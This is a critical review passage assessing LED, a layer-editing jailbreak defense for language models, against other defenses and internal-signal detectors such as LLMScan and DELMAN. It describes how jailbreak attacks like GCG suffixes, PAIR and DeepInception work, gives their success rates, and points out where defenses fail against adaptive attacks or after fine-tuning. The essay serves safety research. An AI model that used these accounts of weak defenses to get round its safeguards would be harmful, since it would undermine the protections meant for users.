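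A successful edit is also weak evidence that the location was right. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When they used the best edits they could find, changing the heads that seemed to encode truthfulness worked as well as retraining the full model, but so did changing 16 heads chosen at random. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked equally well. By the same reasoning, LED's success can't confirm that Mistral's refusal behavior is located in layers 2–6.

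Locations can also change during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked the components that mattered for various tasks while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and found that many of them shifted. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that when a defense protected the layers where refusal can be restored, harmful fine-tuning could still remove refusals through the unprotected layers. Zhao and colleagues write that LED activates more layers in the defense, but they don't report repeating the removal experiment on an edited model, which would test that claim directly.

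### Comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

If the choice of safety layers explains only part of LED's success, the training objective may explain more. One experiment used the same data to compare LED with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. On Mistral-7B, the average success rate over five attacks was 48% after LoRA and 11% after LED. On Llama-2-7B, success rates were as high as 18.5% after LoRA but stayed at or below 0.9% after LED.

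Restricting LoRA to the safety layers did not help much, except against GPTFuzzer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LED does better because it trains the outputs of several late layers toward a refusal, while LoRA trains only the final output. More training data improved LoRA considerably, but it still performed worse than LED.

Their explanation is plausible, and it fits the result for layer 13. But the LoRA baseline looks weak. After training on refusals, Mistral-7B still answered 32.1% of plain harmful requests, which suggests the training was too short or too gentle. The two methods also differ in how they change the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several targets. Running LED with layer 31 as its only target would have isolated it.

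## How the edit compares with other defenses

Besides LoRA, Zhao and colleagues compared LED with five published defenses. Four of them leave the model's weights alone and work on the text that goes in or comes out:

- A perplexity filter rejects prompts that are improbable as text.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4 reword each prompt before the model reads it.
- A self-reminder adds an instruction to avoid harmful content.
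- Self-examination asks the model whether the answer it has just written is harmful. If the model says yes, the user gets a refusal instead.

SafeDecoding, the exception, fine-tunes the model and then adjusts token probabilities as the model generates text, to make refusals more likely and tokens that serve the attack less likely.

| Defense on Mistral-7B | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | DeepInception | Average |
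|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Self-reminder | 84.8% | 53.8% | 77.8% | 71.2% | 100% | 77.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 58.5% | 70.5% | 56.4% | 74.2% | 100% | 71.9% |
| Self-examination | 11.5% | 9.4% | 8.7% | 29.2% | 60.3% | 23.8% |
| SafeDecoding | 14.6% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 18.5% | 15.8% |
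| LED | 10.9% | 8.1% | 11.2% | 13.4% | 13.1% | 11.3% |

LED had the lowest average attack success rate, but it was not the best defense against every attack. The perplexity filter did better on GCG and self-examination did better on AutoDAN, although Zhao and colleagues write that LED "consistently outperforms other strategies". The AutoDAN difference is small enough that it could easily be chance, even with 500 prompts per attack. Self-examination averaged 9.9% over GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, compared with 10.1% for LED, so LED's overall lead over self-examination comes entirely from GPTFuzzer and DeepInception. DeepInception makes the model write long stories with many characters, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model then has trouble finding the harmful content in its own answer.

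They also combined LED with self-examination by having the edited model judge the answers. This improved self-examination against every attack, but on DeepInception it worked less well than having the edited model answer.

The perplexity filter's results follow from how it works. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a small language model, GPT-2, gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. GCG's suffixes are strings of unlikely tokens, so their perplexity is very high. Zhao and colleagues set the limit at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, which means that the filter lets all of those requests through, along with jailbreaks written in readable prose. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of eight defenses that work outside the model, likewise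 found perplexity filtering effective against high-perplexity prompts such as GCG's. None of the eight stopped every attack.

Llama-2-7B leaves less room for improvement, because the five attacks succeeded only 20.8% of the time on average without any defense. LED reduced this to 0.4%, SafeDecoding to 1.2%, paraphrasing to 3.0% and self-examination to 4.3%. The perplexity filter (12.2%) and the self-reminder (15.2%) helped much less.

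### The cost in helpfulness

LED lowered Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score from 7.26 to 7.08 and Llama-2-7B's from 6.55 to 6.48. SafeDecoding lowered them to 6.89 and 5.99, and paraphrasing to 6.71 and 5.81. On Just-Eval, another set of questions with graded answers, LED's advantage on Mistral was narrower. The model's average score fell from 3.44 to 3.28 with LED and to 3.22 with SafeDecoding.

Zhao and colleagues didn't report helpfulness for self-examination, LED's closest rival on three attacks. *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, the paper on Layer-AdvPatcher, reports that self-examination left Mistral's Just-Eval average almost unchanged (4.54 before, 4.56 after) but lowered Llama-2-7B's from 4.44 to 1.69. Presumably Llama-2-7B classified many of its own harmless answers as harmful and replaced them with refusals. So self-examination may be a real alternative to LED on Mistral but useless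 on Llama-2-7B.

Neither MT-Bench nor Just-Eval is designed to measure over-refusal, and the LED paper doesn't test for it separately. So it's unclear whether a model trained on 200 refusals would still explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

### Were the attacks aimed at the edited model?

Zhao and colleagues criticize earlier defenses because adaptive attacks may overcome them, but they didn't test LED against any. They also don't say whether they generated the jailbreak prompts against the original model or the edited one.

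Whether the researchers reran the attacks on the edited model matters a great deal for GCG, because its search uses one particular model's gradients. A suffix found on the original Mistral-7B may fail on the edited version simply because the weights have changed. If they reused old suffixes, the 10.9% success rate would be evidence only that those suffixes mostly stop working, and an attacker who repeated the search on the edited model might do much better. The same figure would be considerably stronger evidence for the defense if they ran each attack against the edited model. PAIR raises a similar problem because it revises its prompts in response to the target model's answers.

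DeepInception uses a fixed template, so its prompts would be much the same whichever model the researchers targeted. LED cut DeepInception's success rate from 100% to 13.1%, which may be the most informative result in the table. It does not show how well LED would work against an attacker who rewrites the template after seeing it fail.

### An outside test of LED

Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DELMAN*, tested LED as a baseline for their own defense. They found no official code, so they wrote their own version and trained it on 200 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. They then ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on requests from HarmBench and three other collections.

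| Defense | Vicuna-7B: attack success | Vicuna-7B: MT-Bench | Llama-2-7B: attack success | Llama-2-7B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 6.77 | 23.2% | 6.89 |
| LoRA | 23.2% | 5.64 | 8.6% | 6.90 |
| SafeDecoding | 10.7% | 6.61 | 1.2% | 6.17 |
| LED | 8.8% | 3.70 | 2.6% | 5.80 |
| DELMAN | 6.7% | 6.84 | 0.1% | 6.31 |

LED still greatly reduced attack success on both models and again beat LoRA trained on the same data. However, Wang and colleagues found that it did worse on the three collections it hadn't been trained on, where DELMAN generalized better.

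In Wang and colleagues' tests of helpfulness, LED lowered Llama-2-7B's MT-Bench score by 16%, compared with the 1% that Zhao and colleagues reported in the LED paper. It lowered Vicuna-7B's score by 45%. Wang and colleagues edited the same six layers of Llama-2-7B and aimed at the same three target layers, so the choice of layers can't explain the different results for that model. LED did little damage to Vicuna-7B on seven narrower tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. Wang and colleagues think the MT-Bench score fell more because the benchmark involves conversations of several turns.

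A rival's reimplementation isn't ideal evidence, and a lower learning rate or different training answers might have preserved more of the score. But LED's training objective has no term that protects ordinary answers, so its effect on helpfulness plausibly depends heavily on such settings. The reported losses of 1–2% may be achievable only with careful tuning.

DELMAN does include such a term. GPT-4 first picks out the harmful word or phrase in each training request, such as "bomb". The method computes how the model represents that word at a chosen layer, averaged over five generated sentences, and calls this the key k. It then searches for an output v that minimizes

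L = −log P(refusal | harmful request) + λ · KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the model's response to "What is a bomb?" before and after the change, so that the model learns to refuse the harmful request without also refusing to define a bomb. A direct calculation then updates the weights so that k leads to v.

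Wang and colleagues made these updates in layers 7 and 8, following MEMIT, a method for editing facts. They did not search for safety layers, yet DELMAN had lower attack success than LED on both models and reduced MT-Bench scores less. This is further evidence that an effective edit doesn't require locating refusal first. DELMAN's dependence on harmful words may be a weakness, though. Wang and colleagues found that harmful words from different collections have similar keys. This should help DELMAN with words missing from the training set, but not with requests that avoid harmful words altogether.

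### Other defenses inside the model

Layer-AdvPatcher, which edits the toxic layers themselves, had mixed results. *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* reports that on Mistral-7B, the average harmfulness rating of answers to GCG prompts fell from 3.88 to 3.22, but the attack success rate rose from 41% to 59%. The success rate of PAIR attacks also rose, from 62.5% to 75%. These results offer some support for leaving the toxic layers alone, as LED does, although they test only one way of editing those layers.

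The same paper shows why attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare, and why a defense that looks better than LED in another paper's table may not be better. For SafeDecoding on Mistral-7B, it reports attack success rates of 39% for GCG, 71% for PAIR and 100% for DeepInception. The LED paper reports 15%, 19% and 19% for the same defense and attacks. Differences in model versions, attack settings or how answers were judged could have contributed.

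Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, propose Activation Boundary Defense, which changes no weights. They studied more than 30,000 prompts and found that the hidden states of jailbreak prompts mostly lie outside the region that plain harmful prompts occupy. Their defense pulls extreme values back toward the average while the model runs. It replaces each value x with

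x′ = α · tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the layer's average value and α and β control how strongly the defense acts. The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, a value of 0.5 becomes about 0.49 and hardly changes, while a value of 5 becomes about 1.97. An automated search picks the layers, and on Vicuna-7B it mainly chose layers 5 and 12.

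The abstract reports that Activation Boundary Defense stopped over 98% of attacks on average. On Llama-2-7B, it stopped 98% across the four attacks in the main table. On Vicuna-7B, it stopped 100% of GCG prompts, 76% of PAIR's, 58% of DeepInception's and 44% of AutoDAN's. SafeDecoding matched it on GCG and beat it on the other three. Gao and colleagues attribute the weak results to Vicuna's lack of safety training. If a model doesn't reliably refuse plain harmful requests, making a jailbreak look like a plain harmful request won't help much. The defense preserved helpfulness, with a Just-Eval average of 3.33 compared with 3.28 for the undefended model.

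### Detecting misbehavior from internal signals

Sun's group has also worked on detection, which leaves the model unchanged and flags prompts when the model is about to give a bad answer. LLMScan, which Zhang and colleagues developed, runs the model many times on each prompt. It replaces each token in turn with a dash and measures how much a sample of the model's attention scores changes. It also skips each layer in turn and records the change in the logit of the first output token.

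Together, these effects form a "causal map". Because prompts differ in length, LLMScan summarizes the token effects by their mean, standard deviation, range, skewness and kurtosis. Small neural networks trained on maps from normal and bad behavior then classify new prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well LLMScan detects lies, jailbreaks, toxic answers and backdoors in four models. They measured AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1. LLMScan averaged above 0.98 across all 56 tests and 0.97 on backdoors, the hardest category.

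In LLMScan's jailbreak test, the "normal" examples were plain harmful requests, which the models would refuse. The test therefore shows that LLMScan can tell a disguised harmful request from an undisguised one, but not how often it would flag harmless prompts, which make up most of what people send to a chat assistant.

It is also unclear how much the interventions contribute. The researchers compared LLMScan with RepE, an earlier method that uses a model's internal representations. RepE was at least as accurate as LLMScan in 8 of the 12 jailbreak tests. LLMScan had the higher average (98% against 95%) because RepE did badly in a few cases, such as AutoDAN on Llama-3.1-8B, where it was 70% accurate.

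In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues compared five kinds of internal signal more directly. They scored each by F1, which combines the share of jailbreaks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The ranges cover four attacks on three models.

| Signal | What the detector uses | F1 on jailbreaks | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Predictions of a classifier at each layer | 0.977–0.997 | 0.12–0.14 |
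| Representations | Distance from the average harmless and harmful hidden states | 0.946–0.992 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Layer consistency | Similarity of hidden states in neighboring layers | 0.746–0.978 | 0.05–0.09 |
| Layers | Effect of skipping one or three layers | 0.712–0.923 | 1.92–2.85 |
| Tokens | Effect of replacing each token | 0.430–0.881 | 2.87–4.37 |

Only the detectors in the last two rows use interventions, and they were the slowest and generally the least accurate. The best detectors are ordinary classifiers trained on hidden states, although the survey presents all its detectors as products of causality analysis. These classifiers are much faster because they need only one run of the model. Not using interventions is no drawback for detection, since a signal can predict a bad answer without causing it. The results give little support to the idea that a good detector needs causal measurements.

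The neuron-based detector caught every jailbreak in the test. It also did well on PAIR and AmpleGCG, a program that generates GCG-style suffixes, although the only attacks in its training data were GCG and AutoDAN. This suggests that it had learned more than the peculiarities of particular attacks.

False alarms could still be a problem. The test had equal numbers of harmless and adversarial prompts, so an F1 of 0.977 with every jailbreak caught means the detector flagged about 4.7% of the harmless ones. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, there would be about 47 false alarms for each jailbreak caught. At the best F1 of 0.997, there would be about six.

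The rate in practice could also be higher, because the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, while the jailbreaks were built on AdvBench requests. A detector could separate the two by subject matter alone, and might then flag a chemistry student's question about explosives. The survey didn't test such prompts. Combining the survey's design with LLMScan's would give a much better idea of what these signals capture, because a detector would have to separate jailbreaks from both plain harmful requests and harmless requests on similar subjects.

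Hallucinations were harder to detect. The best single signal reached an F1 of 0.698 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to provoke false answers. That is barely useful, since a detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.667 on a balanced test. Combining all the signals raised F1 to between 0.956 and 0.987. On Llama-2-7B, the neuron and representation signals scored 0.526 and 0.476 separately but 0.995 together. Zhao and colleagues say that the signals complement each other, but such a large jump should be replicated. The harmless prompts again came from Alpaca, so the combined detector may have learned to recognize TruthfulQA's questions rather than the model's errors.

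### Will the protection last?

High scores on a fixed set of prompts don't guarantee protection against other attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), fluently worded attacks succeeded 74% of the time without a defense. The rate was 75% with a classifier reading an early layer and 73% with one reading a middle layer. These classifiers weren't the group's own detectors, and different training might have produced better ones. Only a guard model, a separate model that screens for harmful content, helped substantially, cutting the rate to 3%. The LED paper describes this kind of external check as superficial.

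Defenses based on hidden states can also fail to stop attackers who know about them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found that one such defense, JBShield, did not eliminate adaptive jailbreaks.

The protection may also weaken without any attack. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. LED's protection lies entirely in the weights, so a company that fine-tuned an edited model on its own documents might undo part of the defense without noticing, though the LED paper doesn't test this.
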